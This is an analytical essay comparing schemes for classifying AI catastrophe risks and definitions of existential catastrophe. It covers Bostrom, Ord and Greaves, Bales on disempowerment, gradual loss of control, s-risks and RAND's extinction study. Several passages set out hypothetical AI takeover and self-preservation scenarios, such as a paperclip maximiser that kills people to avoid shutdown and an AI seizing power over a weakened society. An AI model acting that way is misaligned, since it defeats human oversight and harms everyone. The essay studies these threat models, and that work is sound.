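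In the March 2026 version, Slattery and colleagues could code 1,480 of the risks (86 per cent). They attribute 42 per cent to AI systems, 38 per cent to humans and 21 per cent to "other" (the total exceeds 100 because of rounding). They classify 35 per cent as intentional, 35 per cent as unintentional and about 30 per cent as unclear. Most of the risks (62 per cent) arise after deployment and 13 per cent arise before it, while the remaining 25 per cent span both stages or have no stated time.

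These figures measure how often authors mention each kind of risk, not how dangerous it is. The database contains no estimates of likelihood or severity, and each risk counts equally. The shares also depend on phrasing. "AI systems spread falsehoods" and "people use AI systems to spread falsehoods" could describe the same event, but a coder would reasonably enter a different entity for each. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators might address risks attributed to humans with training requirements and risks attributed to AI with technical standards, but the wording of the source papers seems a weak basis for that choice.

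### Four scenarios under five schemes

Four scenarios show how much the choice of scheme matters. Two of them are the border war and the economy that stops feeding people, as Critch and Tsimerman describe them.

The third is an omnicidal sect. Real sects have had such aims. Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 people and seriously injured 5,800 when it attacked the Tokyo subway in March 1995, and Hendrycks and colleagues say it wanted to bring about the end of the world. Critch and Tsimerman imagine groups that want to punish humanity for its crimes, end its suffering, clear the way for AI or feel the greatest possible power. These groups rehearse their attack in simulated worlds. In this scenario, the sect uses an AI system that a company released for ordinary research.

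The fourth is a paperclip maximiser. A manufacturer installs an AI system to run its factory and expects higher output and no danger. The system becomes far more capable, kills people deliberately because they would otherwise switch it off, and takes over the planet to make paperclips.

Going by each scheme's written definitions, the results are as follows:

| Scheme | Border war | Omnicidal sect | Paperclip maximiser | Economy that stops feeding people |
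|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | On purpose, before deployment | On purpose, after deployment | By mistake, before deployment | Independently, after deployment |
| Turchin and Denkenberger | Human terror or many agents; narrow AI | Human terror; narrow AI | Non-aligned AI; mature AI | Many agents; young AI |
| Critch and Russell | State weaponization | Criminal weaponization | Worse than expected | Diffusion of responsibility |
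| Critch and Tsimerman | Intended by states | Intended by individuals | Intended by AI | Unintentional |
| Slattery and colleagues | Other; unintentional; after deployment | Human; intentional; after deployment | AI; intentional; after deployment | Other; intentional; after deployment |

The sect is the easiest case to classify, since every scheme has a place for people who want to kill. But Critch and Russell's tree doesn't clearly put it in Type 5, because the questions are about the technology's creators, and the company that made the sect's research tool did not intend to harm anyone. Taken literally, the questions lead to Type 2, 3 or 4, depending on what the company expected. Critch and Russell's discussion of Type 5 plainly includes criminals who repurpose other people's technology, but they also list the unexpected repurposing of a research prototype under Type 2.

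Researchers disagree about whom to hold responsible for a catastrophe caused by a paperclip maximiser. Yampolskiy, like Critch and Russell, attributes it to a mistake by the people who built the machine. Critch and Tsimerman, like Slattery and colleagues, attribute it to the machine's intention. Turchin and Denkenberger place the danger in the relationship between the machine and its builders, and add that the blame would lie with AI safety researchers or with a company that had employed too few of them. All of these can be true of the same event. Critch and Tsimerman's classification also depends on how the machine kills people. If it builds over the farmland without attacking anyone, their scheme classes the result as an unintentional omnicide, even though the machine, its goal and the number of deaths are the same.

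The strangest result is in the first and last columns, where Critch and Tsimerman's rules make the border war intentional and the famine unintentional, but a literal reading of the Repository's definitions does the reverse. For Critch and Tsimerman, somebody has to intend to kill, which the generals do and the solar companies don't. In the Repository, an intentional harm is one that somebody expects to result from pursuing a goal. People in the farmland story expect the famine and accept it for the sake of progress, while the leaders in the border war expect their red lines to keep them safe. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a foreseen side effect counts as intended. Anyone who combined the two sources to find out what share of AI catastrophes would be deliberate would be mixing two definitions of intent.

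The border war is also hard to place because its type depends on which technology is being classified. Each government is a unified creator of its own weapons, which suggests Type 6 in Critch and Russell's tree. But the escalation needed both fleets, so neither government created it alone. If the technology is the combined system of two armies, no single group is accountable for it, and the scenario falls under Type 1 at the tree's first question. The war could also fit two places in Turchin and Denkenberger's grid, because they put national AI weapons under "terror" and arms races under the interaction of many agents.

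### Can a scheme cover everything without overlap?

A classification can cover every risk without being useful. Critch and Russell give the example of sorting risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number. Their own tree covers everything partly because Type 1 includes anything that lacks an accountable creator, and they describe that type as a hedge against gaps in the others. The Repository covers everything by including an "other" category, which holds between a fifth and a third of the risks on each axis.

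Critch and Russell say Yampolskiy's matrix is incomplete because it assumes that a system's creators share one intention. When many systems with different makers interact, there may be no shared intention to examine. Yampolskiy notes in passing that AI systems that are safe individually may become dangerous together, but he puts this under systems that modify themselves, which is not what happens in the scenario where the farms disappear. Turchin and Denkenberger hope to map the future with exhaustive lists of scenarios, but admit that their several dozen probably miss some of the most serious.

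Critch and Tsimerman make the strongest claim, that any omnicide must fall into at least one of their classes. The claim holds up well, because an intention to kill is either present or absent, and it is hard to think of anyone who could have one other than a state, an institution, an individual or a machine. But it covers only killing, and humanity could also end because people stop having children. In *R.U.R.*, they had stopped before the robots revolted. If the robots had stayed peaceful, the last generation would have died of old age, and none of the classes would have covered the extinction. Critch and Tsimerman leave out such cases because they are slower and so arguably less urgent, and apologise in case this is a conceptual or moral failing.

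Keeping the classes from overlapping is harder. Yampolskiy concedes that most of the problems he lists could go in several cells, and puts each where he thinks it is most likely to occur. Critch and Tsimerman's first-match rule guarantees a single answer, but the answer depends on the order of the list. If AI systems came before states, the case of the machine that kills on government orders would be classed as omnicide by AI. Their rule therefore gives a low count of omnicides by AI, since a case goes in that class only when no human group qualifies first.

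Claims of this kind can also become stronger as other studies reuse a scheme. Besides using the three codes, the Repository classifies risks by type of harm, into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Slattery and colleagues state that the domains are not mutually exclusive and that some risks span several. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts by some of the same researchers, describes the 24 subdomains as designed to be mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive. The experts had to rate clearly distinct risks, so the subdomains needed to be mutually exclusive. If a danger falls into two subdomains, it affects both ratings, and adding those ratings counts it twice.

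Even a scheme with clean boundaries is useful only if different people apply it in the same way. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether outsiders using the Repository's codes would agree. They also did not have two people independently extract and code every risk. The farmland story suggests that people could disagree considerably about intent.

Most of these difficulties arise because disasters usually have several causes. Turchin and Denkenberger accept this, but believe that most accidents have one main contributor and that prevention should concentrate there. Their example is the 2018 Uber crash. They classify the safety driver's failure to watch the road as human error, but then recommend improving the car's ability to recognise pedestrians, although the car had detected the pedestrian in time. The main contributor could arguably also be the engineers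 who had switched off the emergency brake, or the new chief executive they wanted to impress.

Sienicki and Sienicki treat what starts a disaster separately from what spreads it, what prevents people from intervening and what prevents recovery, so they avoid choosing a single category for it. For example, a sect might start an epidemic with an AI system that works exactly as its makers intended. The epidemic might spread because competing companies had dropped their safety checks, and officials might respond too late because they relied on faulty software. A health ministry that classified this disaster as "misuse" would describe its start well enough, but would learn very little about where it could have been stopped.

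### Separate axes instead of one tree

In a decision tree, an early answer can rule out all the later questions. Critch and Russell's tree, for instance, has no place to record whether anyone meant harm if a scenario has no accountable creator. Several schemes from 2025 and 2026 therefore record each feature independently, as the Repository does with its three codes.

Chin uses the most features, seven in all. Three are intent, competence and whether a human or an AI system acts. The other four are whether one agent or several cause the harm, whether the harm follows a straight path or involves feedback and cascades, whether it reaches people outside the activity, and whether it is a direct or a secondary effect. Six of the features have two values and one has three, so there are 192 possible combinations. Chin argues that AI changes too fast for fixed categories, and points to psychiatry,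 where doctors have learned to use scales alongside diagnoses.

He applies the features to six familiar dangers. He lists the intent behind a sudden takeover by a superintelligent machine as "variable", because the machine needs only to be competent. Gradual loss of control is unintentional, involves many agents and follows no straight path. This combination describes the disappearing farms better than any single label in the table. Nine of his 42 entries are "variable", which is honest, but in those cases the feature doesn't help to characterise the danger.

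More features also create more chances to disagree. Chin codes the competence of gradual loss of control as "variable" in his discussion but as "competent" in his summary table. He also codes weapons of mass destruction as harming mainly those directly involved in the activity, though the victims of an engineered epidemic would not have been involved.

*Astra* (2026) has three axes much like the Repository's, but divides timing into development, deployment and use, which separates a flaw in the training data from a user's excessive trust in the system. Its rules attribute failures caused by poor design to the AI system, whereas Critch and Russell would trace them to the designers. Separate axes do not settle this disagreement, because each axis still needs a rule for assigning responsibility.

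Planners can also use such axes to choose which scenarios to prepare for. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) warn against picking scenarios by hand. Of 15 scenarios that the US emergency agency FEMA once used for national planning, 12 involved terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities officials drew up from them. Mengesha and colleagues instead start with four classes of AI crisis: concentration of power, loss of control, biological threats and cyberattacks. For each class they choose three two-way distinctions, such as intended or unintended, and autonomous or under human control. They then look for a scenario that fits each of the eight combinations, preferring more severe scenarios where several fit. The resulting library has 28 scenarios.

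They then rated how much various government capabilities, such as shutting down an AI system's computing power, would help in each scenario. The number of capabilities rated essential to a scenario varied about as much within a class as between classes. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that planners should pay more attention to the axes than to labels such as "cyberattack". The evidence for this is thin, because they rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves. They had also picked the scenarios in each class to be as different from one another as possible, which would itself produce some of the variation within a class.

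One of their axes, "legitimacy", is nonetheless missing from all the older schemes. It records whether the actor has the authority to use the AI system for that purpose. The sect and the generals both intend to kill, and both may use highly autonomous machines, but only the generals are authorized to do so. The police can arrest the sect, while stopping the generals would take a treaty or a change of government.

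These schemes still allow only one entry for intent per scenario, which is not enough for the border war. The leaders mean to kill enemy soldiers if they must, nobody means to kill everyone, and the drones may have no intentions beyond defending the border. A coder could capture all of this by recording what each party intended, without having to decide whether the war as a whole was deliberate.

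## Must a catastrophe end in human extinction?

Critch and Tsimerman's scheme covers only events that kill nearly everyone. Most philosophers who write about the worst possible disasters use a wider category, existential catastrophe, which includes some futures in which billions of people survive. Ranking two disasters by how many people die can give the opposite order from ranking them by how much of humanity's future is lost.

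### Bostrom and Ord on lost potential

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorts dangers by scope (personal, local or global) and by severity (endurable or terminal). For one person, a stolen car is endurable and a fatal crash is terminal. At the local level, a recession in one country is endurable and a genocide is terminal. Existential risks are global and terminal, which means the bad outcome would either annihilate the intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

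Bostrom uses "terminal" for some harms that are not deadly, such as a life sentence for a prisoner or permanent enslavement for a people. He counts a world war with conventional weapons, and even a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years, as endurable because humanity could eventually recover from either.

He divides existential disasters into four kinds, and only the first has to involve extinction:

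- In a *bang*, intelligent life dies out fairly suddenly, by accident or through deliberate destruction.
- In a *crunch*, human life goes on but never develops into "posthumanity", roughly a civilisation with abilities far beyond ours. Bostrom's example is the static world government of *Brave New World*.
- In a *shriek*, a posthuman civilisation arises but realises only a sliver of what would have been desirable. For instance, the first person to run as software might make himself vastly more intelligent and stop anyone else from following.
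- In a *whimper*, such a civilisation gradually loses nearly everything people value, perhaps through evolutionary competition.

A badly programmed superintelligence appears in this list twice, as a bang if it kills everyone and as a shriek if it takes over and carries out its faulty goals. The crunch category also contains a value judgement that many people would reject. A world of contented farmers who never go beyond today's technology counts as an existential disaster, which will seem odd to anyone who never hoped for a posthuman future.

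In 2013, Bostrom reworded the definition to cover "premature" extinction and the permanent, drastic destruction of the potential for "desirable" development. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He doesn't mention extinction separately because an extinct species has no potential left. Ord (2020) describes three types in *The precipice*: a world without humans, a world where civilisation has collapsed and cannot recover, and an "unrecoverable dystopia", where civilisation survives in a terrible form. In a passage quoted in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, he also includes incomplete destruction with a remote chance of recovery, and says that he leaves the thresholds vague.

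### Why extinction alone fails as a definition

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) starts with the simplest definition, human extinction, and revises it until she concludes that it is inadequate. She first adds "premature", because humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run out of usable energy, and that is not a catastrophe in any sense that affects decisions.

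The second repair concerns the word "human". Greaves gives two reasons why losing humanity would matter more than losing another species, even from an impartial point of view. People have an especially high capacity for well-being, and their intelligence has let them greatly increase their numbers and living standards and might let them settle other planets. Successors with the same two properties could carry on whatever was valuable about humanity. They might be our own descendants after long evolution, genetically enhanced people or artificial minds. Greaves thinks replacement by such beings "need not be a catastrophe". The successors might not even need feelings of their own, provided that they created large numbers of other beings who lived well.

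Ord's definition is similarly broad. As Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?* points out, he does not mean "humanity" to exclude other animals or successors to *Homo sapiens*.

In AI 2027, Consensus-1 replaces people with approving, human-like creatures, which makes this a harder case. By Greaves's test, the long-run loss depends on whether those creatures are conscious, how well their lives go and how many such lives there will be. Their approval doesn't answer these questions, because Consensus-1 engineered them to approve. Even if they were blissfully happy, Consensus-1 would still have murdered billions of people. Greaves's test measures how much value the future holds and doesn't cover whether anyone had the right to bring it about.

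Her remaining corrections to the definition concern place. Earth becoming uninhabitable would not in itself be an existential catastrophe if humans flourished on Mars. The survival of unrelated aliens in another galaxy, however, would not make up for our loss. The resulting wording is "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

Counting only early human extinction as a catastrophe leaves out futures that seem about as bad. Greaves lists a nuclear war or pandemic after which a small population lives at subsistence level forever, a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to keep permanent control of the world, and climate change that permanently cuts the number of people the Earth can support.

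How bad extinction would be depends on questions long disputed in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people exist. According to the total view, the goodness of an outcome is the sum of the well-being in all lives ever lived. Early extinction is then enormously bad, because it could prevent trillions of good lives. Person-affecting views hold, roughly, that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody. Someone who never exists cannot be harmed, so on such a view the main harm of extinction may be to those who die. Greaves says only that it is less clear what these views imply. People who give much more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness are less likely to think extinction bad at all. Some also argue that humans harm animals so much that early extinction would be an improvement, even on the total view.

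People who hold these views could still dread a permanent tyranny, so they also need a word for disasters on that scale. Greaves assumes for simplicity that extinction would be enormously bad, and defines an existential catastrophe as anything nearly as bad or worse. She admits that someone who rejects this assumption would need a different benchmark. Bostrom similarly concedes that if it really were better not to exist, he would not count a voluntary end of the species as a disaster.

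### How to measure what an event costs

The most direct way to apply the yardstick is to define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Greaves measures that value from a baseline in which everyone dies at once and without pain. Under this definition, nobody can tell at the time whether an existential catastrophe has happened. If a dictatorship that looked permanent fell after twenty years, its rise would turn out not to have been one. The definition can also count a good deed as an existential catastrophe. If you help a stranger across the road, you slightly change whom he meets and which children are later born. If a descendant of one of those children enslaves the world a century later, your help was an existential catastrophe. Greaves thinks one could accept this result, but it is a strange use of the word.

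The alternative is to use expected value: take each way the future might go, multiply its value by its probability, and add up the results. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, proposed a definition of this kind, and Greaves develops one of her own. In slightly simplified form, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

E(V) − E(V if C) > α × [E(V) − E(V if X)]

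Here V is value, E(V) is its expected value before the event, X is immediate and painless extinction, and α is a large fraction. The left side is the loss in expected value from the event, and the right side is α times the loss from extinction. Greaves suggests 90 per cent for α but says 50 per cent would also be reasonable.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an undisturbed future is worth 100 and immediate extinction 0. In the first event, a tyranny takes over the world without killing many people. It has a 90 per cent chance of lasting, which would leave a future worth 5, and a 10 per cent chance of ending, which would leave one worth 90. The expected value is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 90 = 13.5. In the second event, a disaster kills most people. The survivors have a 95 per cent chance of recovering fully, which would leave a future worth 95, and a 5 per cent chance of never rebuilding,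 which would leave one worth 5. The expected value is 0.95 × 95 + 0.05 × 5 = 90.5.

| | Lasting or failing tyranny | Disaster that kills most people |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value afterwards | 13.5 | 90.5 |
| Expected loss | 86.5 | 9.5 |
| Chance of a future worth only 5 | 90% | 5% |
| Best future still possible | 90 | 95 |

The existential loss from the deadlier event is about one-ninth of the loss from the other event. The deadlier event still has a 5 per cent chance of ruining the future, which is an existential risk and a good reason to prevent it, apart from the deaths.

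The tyranny lowers expected value by 86.5 points, so it is an existential catastrophe if α is 50 per cent but falls just short if α is 90 per cent. Greaves's own example is a dictatorship with only a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown. On the same assumptions, the expected value is 5.85, a loss of more than 94 points, so this dictatorship is an existential catastrophe at either threshold.

The billions of deaths account for the five points between an undisturbed future and a full recovery. That small a difference makes sense only if the future is very long and a life counts the same whenever it is lived. Bostrom similarly writes that even the world wars and the Black Death were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Anyone who gives extra weight to people now alive will put the recovered future lower than 95. To reverse the ranking, they would have to put it below about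 14. Few people who care about later generations at all would go that low, though people who care only about the living could. Bostrom leaves open a related question, whether a desirable future has to contain as many of today's people as possible. If it does, even a smooth but slow route to posthumanity would be an existential disaster, because almost everyone now alive would die on the way.

The word "if" in the formula is also ambiguous, because it could cover what an event reveals as well as what it causes. Suppose a dictatorship has secretly made itself permanent, while its subjects reasonably believe it has an 80 per cent chance of falling. On the same scale, their future has an expected value of 73. When they learn the truth, the figure drops to 5. The discovery seems to have destroyed 93 per cent of the future's expected value, although the dictatorship's hold on power hasn't changed.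 Greaves avoids this by counting only what an event would cause, so the catastrophe is the takeover rather than the discovery.

Definitions in terms of potential are problematic because it is unclear what "potential" means. If it means the best future that remains possible, both events in the table leave it almost unchanged, since even the tyranny might end. Strictly speaking, even extinction might leave it unchanged, because physics allows an extremely improbable fluctuation to put every atom of humanity back in place. Ord considers another reading, in which potential is how well things would go if humanity acted as well as it could. Greaves replies that a permanent dictatorship is a catastrophe precisely because people will not act as well as they could. She concludes that the best reading of "potential" is expected value, and that it would be less confusing to use that term.

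Greaves's preferred definition has the odd consequence that humanity could recover from an existential catastrophe. If the tyranny in the example fell, the expected value of the future would jump from 13.5 to 90. Greaves would describe this as an existential catastrophe followed by an "existential eucatastrophe", Cotton-Barratt and Ord's term for an event as good as an existential catastrophe is bad. The words have a stricter meaning for Sienicki and Sienicki, for whom a low chance of recovery does not make a collapse irreversible, any more than a low chance of survival makes a patient dead. Their usage suits a historian looking back. Greaves's definition is better for a resistance movement deciding how much to risk on the first day of the dictatorship, because the movement has only probabilities to go on.

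### Losing power in three ways

Disempowerment is the most discussed outcome in which people survive. The word covers several losses, and in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes three that AI systems could inflict if they acquired great power.

*Domination* is illegitimate power over others, the ability to make them do what they otherwise would not. A good basketball coach also has power over the team, but it is legitimate because the players have agreed to it and benefit from it. Some philosophers hold that people are dominated if someone could control them in this way, even if nobody does. Bales thinks machines that ran the army and the economy would fairly clearly dominate us in that sense, so he focuses on whether they would use their power. *Incapacitation* is the loss of the ability to build a good life, which includes finding food and shelter, forming friendships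 and doing something meaningful. *Disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over where civilisation goes.

Disenfranchisement, incapacitation and domination can occur separately. Suppose that machines ran the rest of the solar system but left people alone on one pleasant continent. The inhabitants could live as they liked and would take no orders, but they would have no say in what became of civilisation. They would be disenfranchised but neither incapacitated nor actively dominated. Colossus dominates and disenfranchises people but promises them abundance. Williamson's household robots do both and also incapacitate people by taking away everything worth doing.

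A human dictatorship does not fit Bales's third category. If one person decides everything, a human still directs civilisation, so humanity as a species is not disenfranchised, even though nearly all of its members are powerless. The same is true of rule by the small committee that controls the machines at the end of AI 2027's "slowdown" story. Sienicki and Sienicki leave open how influence must be spread among people for humanity to count as having it, and anyone trying to measure disempowerment would have to settle that first.

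Extinction would normally bring disenfranchisement with it, because dead people have no influence. Disenfranchisement could also make extinction more likely. People who want humanity to continue now make many important decisions, and disenfranchisement would remove that protection, though it would not by itself kill anyone.

Disempowerment that kills nobody may still be an existential catastrophe. If the term is defined by expected value, the answer depends on what the machines do and on how much self-government is worth. If a medical AI took over every government and kept everyone healthy, humanity would lose little if long lives are what matters, but a great deal if people's lives are fully their own only when they can help decide the rules. Bales mostly sets aside whether disempowerment is bad, but notes that a cruel dictator's loss of control differs from a democracy's. Sienicki and Sienicki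 treat permanent disempowerment as existential, while acknowledging that this involves a judgement about which kinds of influence matter.

Bales does not expect AI to seek power insatiably. He concludes that several forms of disempowerment could follow if AI did gain power, but that the most radical ones would require it to become extremely powerful. He considers the case for expecting that still speculative.

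### Disaster without a decisive day

Machines could end up in charge without seizing power. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) calls this possibility "systemic control loss". Others call it gradual disempowerment, the name Kulveit and colleagues gave it in 2025.

As in Critch and Russell's production web, companies hand work to AI systems one sensible decision at a time, because those that refuse lose business. Armies and governments face the same pressure, and eventually AI systems make most of the choices that shape society. Bales cites Kulveit and colleagues for the idea that a society driven by fewer humans will probably become less friendly to them. One reason is that a government that needs its citizens to pay taxes and serve as soldiers has to keep them reasonably content, and this need would shrink if machines generated the tax revenue and did the fighting.

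Bales adds two reasons why the results could be bad even if every system did exactly what its owner asked. First, owners have conflicting interests, so their machines might compete ruthlessly on their behalf, even fighting wars that leave the winners worse off. Second, machines work best towards targets that are easy to measure. An AI system that maximised national income might do so through a polluting industrial policy that made people miserable. Bales grants that the world already looks somewhat like this, but he expects AI to concentrate the benefits in fewer hands and to make mistakes on a larger scale. By then people might have lost the skills they would need to step in, and any group that relied less on AI while others did not would fall behind.

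The claim that humanity could permanently lose control by delegating to machines is weakest on permanence, since people often take work back when they are unhappy with how it is done. Sienicki and Sienicki count a loss of control as permanent only if no realistic way to restore it remains. Heavy dependence on machines, or even a long interruption of human control, is not enough. But they also warn against leaving this route out of risk estimates. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that AI causes a worldwide disaster, and an 80 per cent chance that humanity would then still avoid extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. The risk of an existential outcome by way of disaster is then 2 per cent. Treating that figure as the total risk assumes that the chance of an existential outcome without a disaster is zero.

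Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two routes to existential catastrophe. The *decisive* hypothesis is the familiar one, in which a superintelligent machine causes an abrupt, enormous event. Ord calls a true existential catastrophe "the decisive moment of human history", when humanity failed. According to the *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller disruptions wear down society's resilience over a long time, until a shock it could once have absorbed causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission on its own seems trivial.

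The two routes differ in how harm spreads. In the decisive case, one machine can reach every important system, each success strengthens it, and nothing counteracts it. In the accumulative case, many AI systems affect different parts of society, and those parts then affect one another. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2035. People can't tell fake videos from real ones, and criminals break into homes through smart mirrors and refrigerators, then link the hacked devices into networks that can attack power grids. Governments watch everyone, so people censor themselves and stop trusting institutions. Trading programs make markets swing faster, and small private laboratories can design dangerous germs. None of these problems requires a superintelligence, and people already work on each of them.

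The main attraction of the accumulative hypothesis is that it connects everyday harms to existential risk. Researchers often treat the two as separate subjects, sometimes with open hostility. Kasirzadeh cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, who said his concerns differed from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious". If the hypothesis is right, work on surveillance and disinformation is also work to prevent existential catastrophe.

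Gradual losses also create a problem for definitions that require a catastrophe to be an event. Suppose that thirty successive changes each destroy 5 per cent of the remaining expected value. None comes near a threshold of 50 per cent, but together they reduce an initial value of 100 to about 21. Counting the whole series as a single event would satisfy the definition, but the definition would not be useful as an alarm, because at no point could anyone have said that the catastrophe was happening that day.

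Bales's polycrisis model is closely related but describes in more detail how the harms would interact. He starts from fairly undramatic assumptions: power remains spread among many people and institutions, change is slow enough for humans to follow, and no AI system is insatiable in the way the paperclip maximiser is. He claims that AI will cause a number of separate harms, that these will make one another much worse, and that the total could amount to an existential catastrophe.

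The second claim carries most of the weight. Bales supports it by arguing that some harms weaken society's ability to deal with all the others:

- Unemployment and inequality can create a group of ambitious, frustrated people who want to overthrow the existing elite, and popular anger for them to draw on. States distracted by unrest govern badly.
- Repeated emergencies exhaust institutions. During the worst periods of the Covid pandemic, British health services had little capacity to spare for anything else.
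- Rich people can buy protection from many of the harms, in private hospitals and gated communities, so those with the most power to act have the least reason to.
- Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what is wrong.

From there he sees three ways to an existential catastrophe. The first is an extreme concentration of power in totalitarian states or monopolies that use AI to keep their power. The second is a systemic loss of control. The third is an AI takeover, which becomes easier in a society that has already handed most of its power to machines and can no longer organise resistance. An AI system would then need less ability to succeed, and a weaker desire for power would be enough for it to judge the attempt worth the risk.

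Bales claims only that all this is plausible enough to deserve study, as NASA studies ways a mission could fail without predicting that it will. He deliberately leaves out the good that AI might do, and he concedes that harms can also offset one another. A spectacular accident, for example, might lead to rules that prevent worse ones. The model also has some internal tension, because its early stages depend on weak states and a lasting tyranny needs a strong one. Bales answers that different states could go different ways, or that a weak state could fall to a coup and then become strong. History has examples of this, but it adds another step that has to happen.

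How quickly a disaster arrives doesn't determine how many people survive it. Small harms could accumulate until humans go extinct, and a sudden seizure of power could leave everybody alive. Descriptions of AI risk nevertheless often pair sudden takeover with extinction and slow decline with survival.

### Futures worse than extinction

Extinction is worth 0 on the scale used above, but a future can be worth less than 0. Suppose the lasting tyranny ran torture camps on such a scale that its future was worth −50. The expected value would be 0.9 × (−50) + 0.1 × 90 = −36. The tyranny would lower the expected value by 136 points, compared with 100 for extinction.

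Researchers call the danger of suffering on an enormous scale a suffering risk, or s-risk. Definitions that refer only to lost potential put an empty planet and a planet of torture chambers in the same class, because both have lost their potential for anything good, even though the second is far worse. Bostrom does acknowledge, in discussing shrieks, that a world built around one selfish mind's preferences could be "worse than worthless". An expected-value calculation includes how much worse the second planet is, at least for those who accept that happiness and misery can be added up on one scale.

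The number of victims matters as well as the intensity of their suffering. AM, the computer in Ellison's story, torments its five captives about as badly as a writer could imagine, but nearly all the value lost in its war was in the lives of the billions who died and the generations who were never born. AM would need billions of captives to be a suffering risk in the usual sense.

Greaves considers a case where the suffering is vast but short. A sadist creates so many tortured people in the twenty-first century that they outnumber everyone expected to live after 2200. Then he dies, his victims leave no descendants, and life returns to normal. The loss could equal that of extinction, so a definition based only on expected value would count it as an existential catastrophe. Greaves prefers a definition that excludes this case by requiring the loss to be permanent, because the realistic dangers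 all permanently lower the value of the future. She calls the example unrealistic. It would be less so if computer programs could suffer, since the owner of such a program could make millions of copies.

People who prioritize preventing suffering may reach very different practical conclusions than others who accept the same forecasts. A permanent dystopia requires humanity to survive, so a policy that prevents extinction could make dystopia more likely. Someone on the total view who expects the future to be good would treat that as a side effect to monitor, while someone who thinks no amount of happiness makes up for extreme suffering might see it as a reason to oppose the policy.

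### The case for keeping extinction separate

One reason to still distinguish extinction from the larger category is that it is final. Once the last human dies, nobody is left to stage a revolt or rediscover farming. But a tyranny is "permanent" only according to a forecast, and people have been wrong before about how long empires would last. Defenders of the wider category can reply that this is a difference in how sure we can be. If a regime really cannot be removed, its subjects have lost the future just as finally, even though they would not live long enough to confirm it.

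Extinction is also a clearer criterion than the loss of most of the future's value, because whether any humans are alive is a question of fact. Judgments about lost value depend on what one thinks valuable, and researchers may let their own hopes influence them, as the crunch category suggests. Cremer and Kemp, in *Democratising Risk*, object that a "Techno-Utopian Approach" dominates the field and defines existential risk by the loss of very large quantities of value rather than extinction. Greaves reports that Cotton-Barratt and Ord have themselves seen some advantages in a purely descriptive definition, partly because scientists are often discouraged from using evaluative terms.

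The reply is that extinction is also hard to define precisely, and that defining it involves value judgments. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish a species that has died out from one whose last members are alive but can no longer have children. Whether artificial or heavily altered descendants would count as humanity's survival depends less on biology than on what we want to preserve. Anyone who treats extinction as the most important outcome to prevent has also made a value judgment that it is worse than the others.

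Another argument is that extinction is easier to communicate. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, Ord called it the "most striking and most graspable form of existential risk". Nearly everyone understands what it would mean for all people to die, whereas "existential" and "doom" could mean almost anything serious. AI researchers often quote their p(doom), a personal estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, some of them mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. The article gives figures of 99.99 per cent for Yampolskiy, around 20 per cent for Elon Musk, and 10 to 25 per cent for Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who was estimating the chance of a "catastrophic outcome". These estimates may differ because people disagree about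 AI or because they define doom differently, and a reader who sees only the numbers cannot tell which.

*Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* recommends saying "extinction" whenever one means extinction. *Extinction of the human species*, a review article, follows this practice and treats extinction separately from irrecoverable collapse and from what it calls "more esoteric dystopian scenarios". A claim of extinction needs the extra evidence that Sienicki and Sienicki demand about why no scattered group would survive.

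The risk of extinction cannot guide decisions by itself. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction, and the future is otherwise worth 100, so its expected value is 90. A world government with total surveillance of every laboratory and computer would halve the risk of extinction but carry a 10 per cent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny worth 5. The expected value would then fall to 0.85 × 100 + 0.1 × 5 = 85.5. An official whose only aim was to prevent extinction would still support the plan.

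It therefore makes sense to keep both terms and give each outcome its own probability. Forecasters should not add these probabilities together because, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, the outcomes can overlap. A civilisation might first lose control of its machines and then die out.

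## Could AI kill everyone, and would it after taking control?

Losing control to AI would lead to extinction only if the AI could kill everyone and either wanted to or had too little reason not to. Researchers have mostly studied ability and motive separately. The best-known study of ability comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The debate about motive has taken place largely in blog posts and their comments, so it has produced more arguments than data.

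### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published by RAND in May 2025, examines how an AI system could wipe out humanity. It covers only whether AI could succeed, not whether it would try, and it does not count a collapse of civilisation that leaves survivors. Michael Vermeer, a scientist who worked on the paper with an engineer and a mathematician, describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The three hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat", because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely scattered. They tested this hypothesis against nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

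Some people would probably survive a nuclear war even if an AI system launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. The weapons are too few to hit everyone or irradiate all the farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

The team considered an engineered pandemic a plausible extinction threat. But a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population. To cause extinction, the attacker would also have to find a way to reach communities that had isolated themselves once they saw what was happening.

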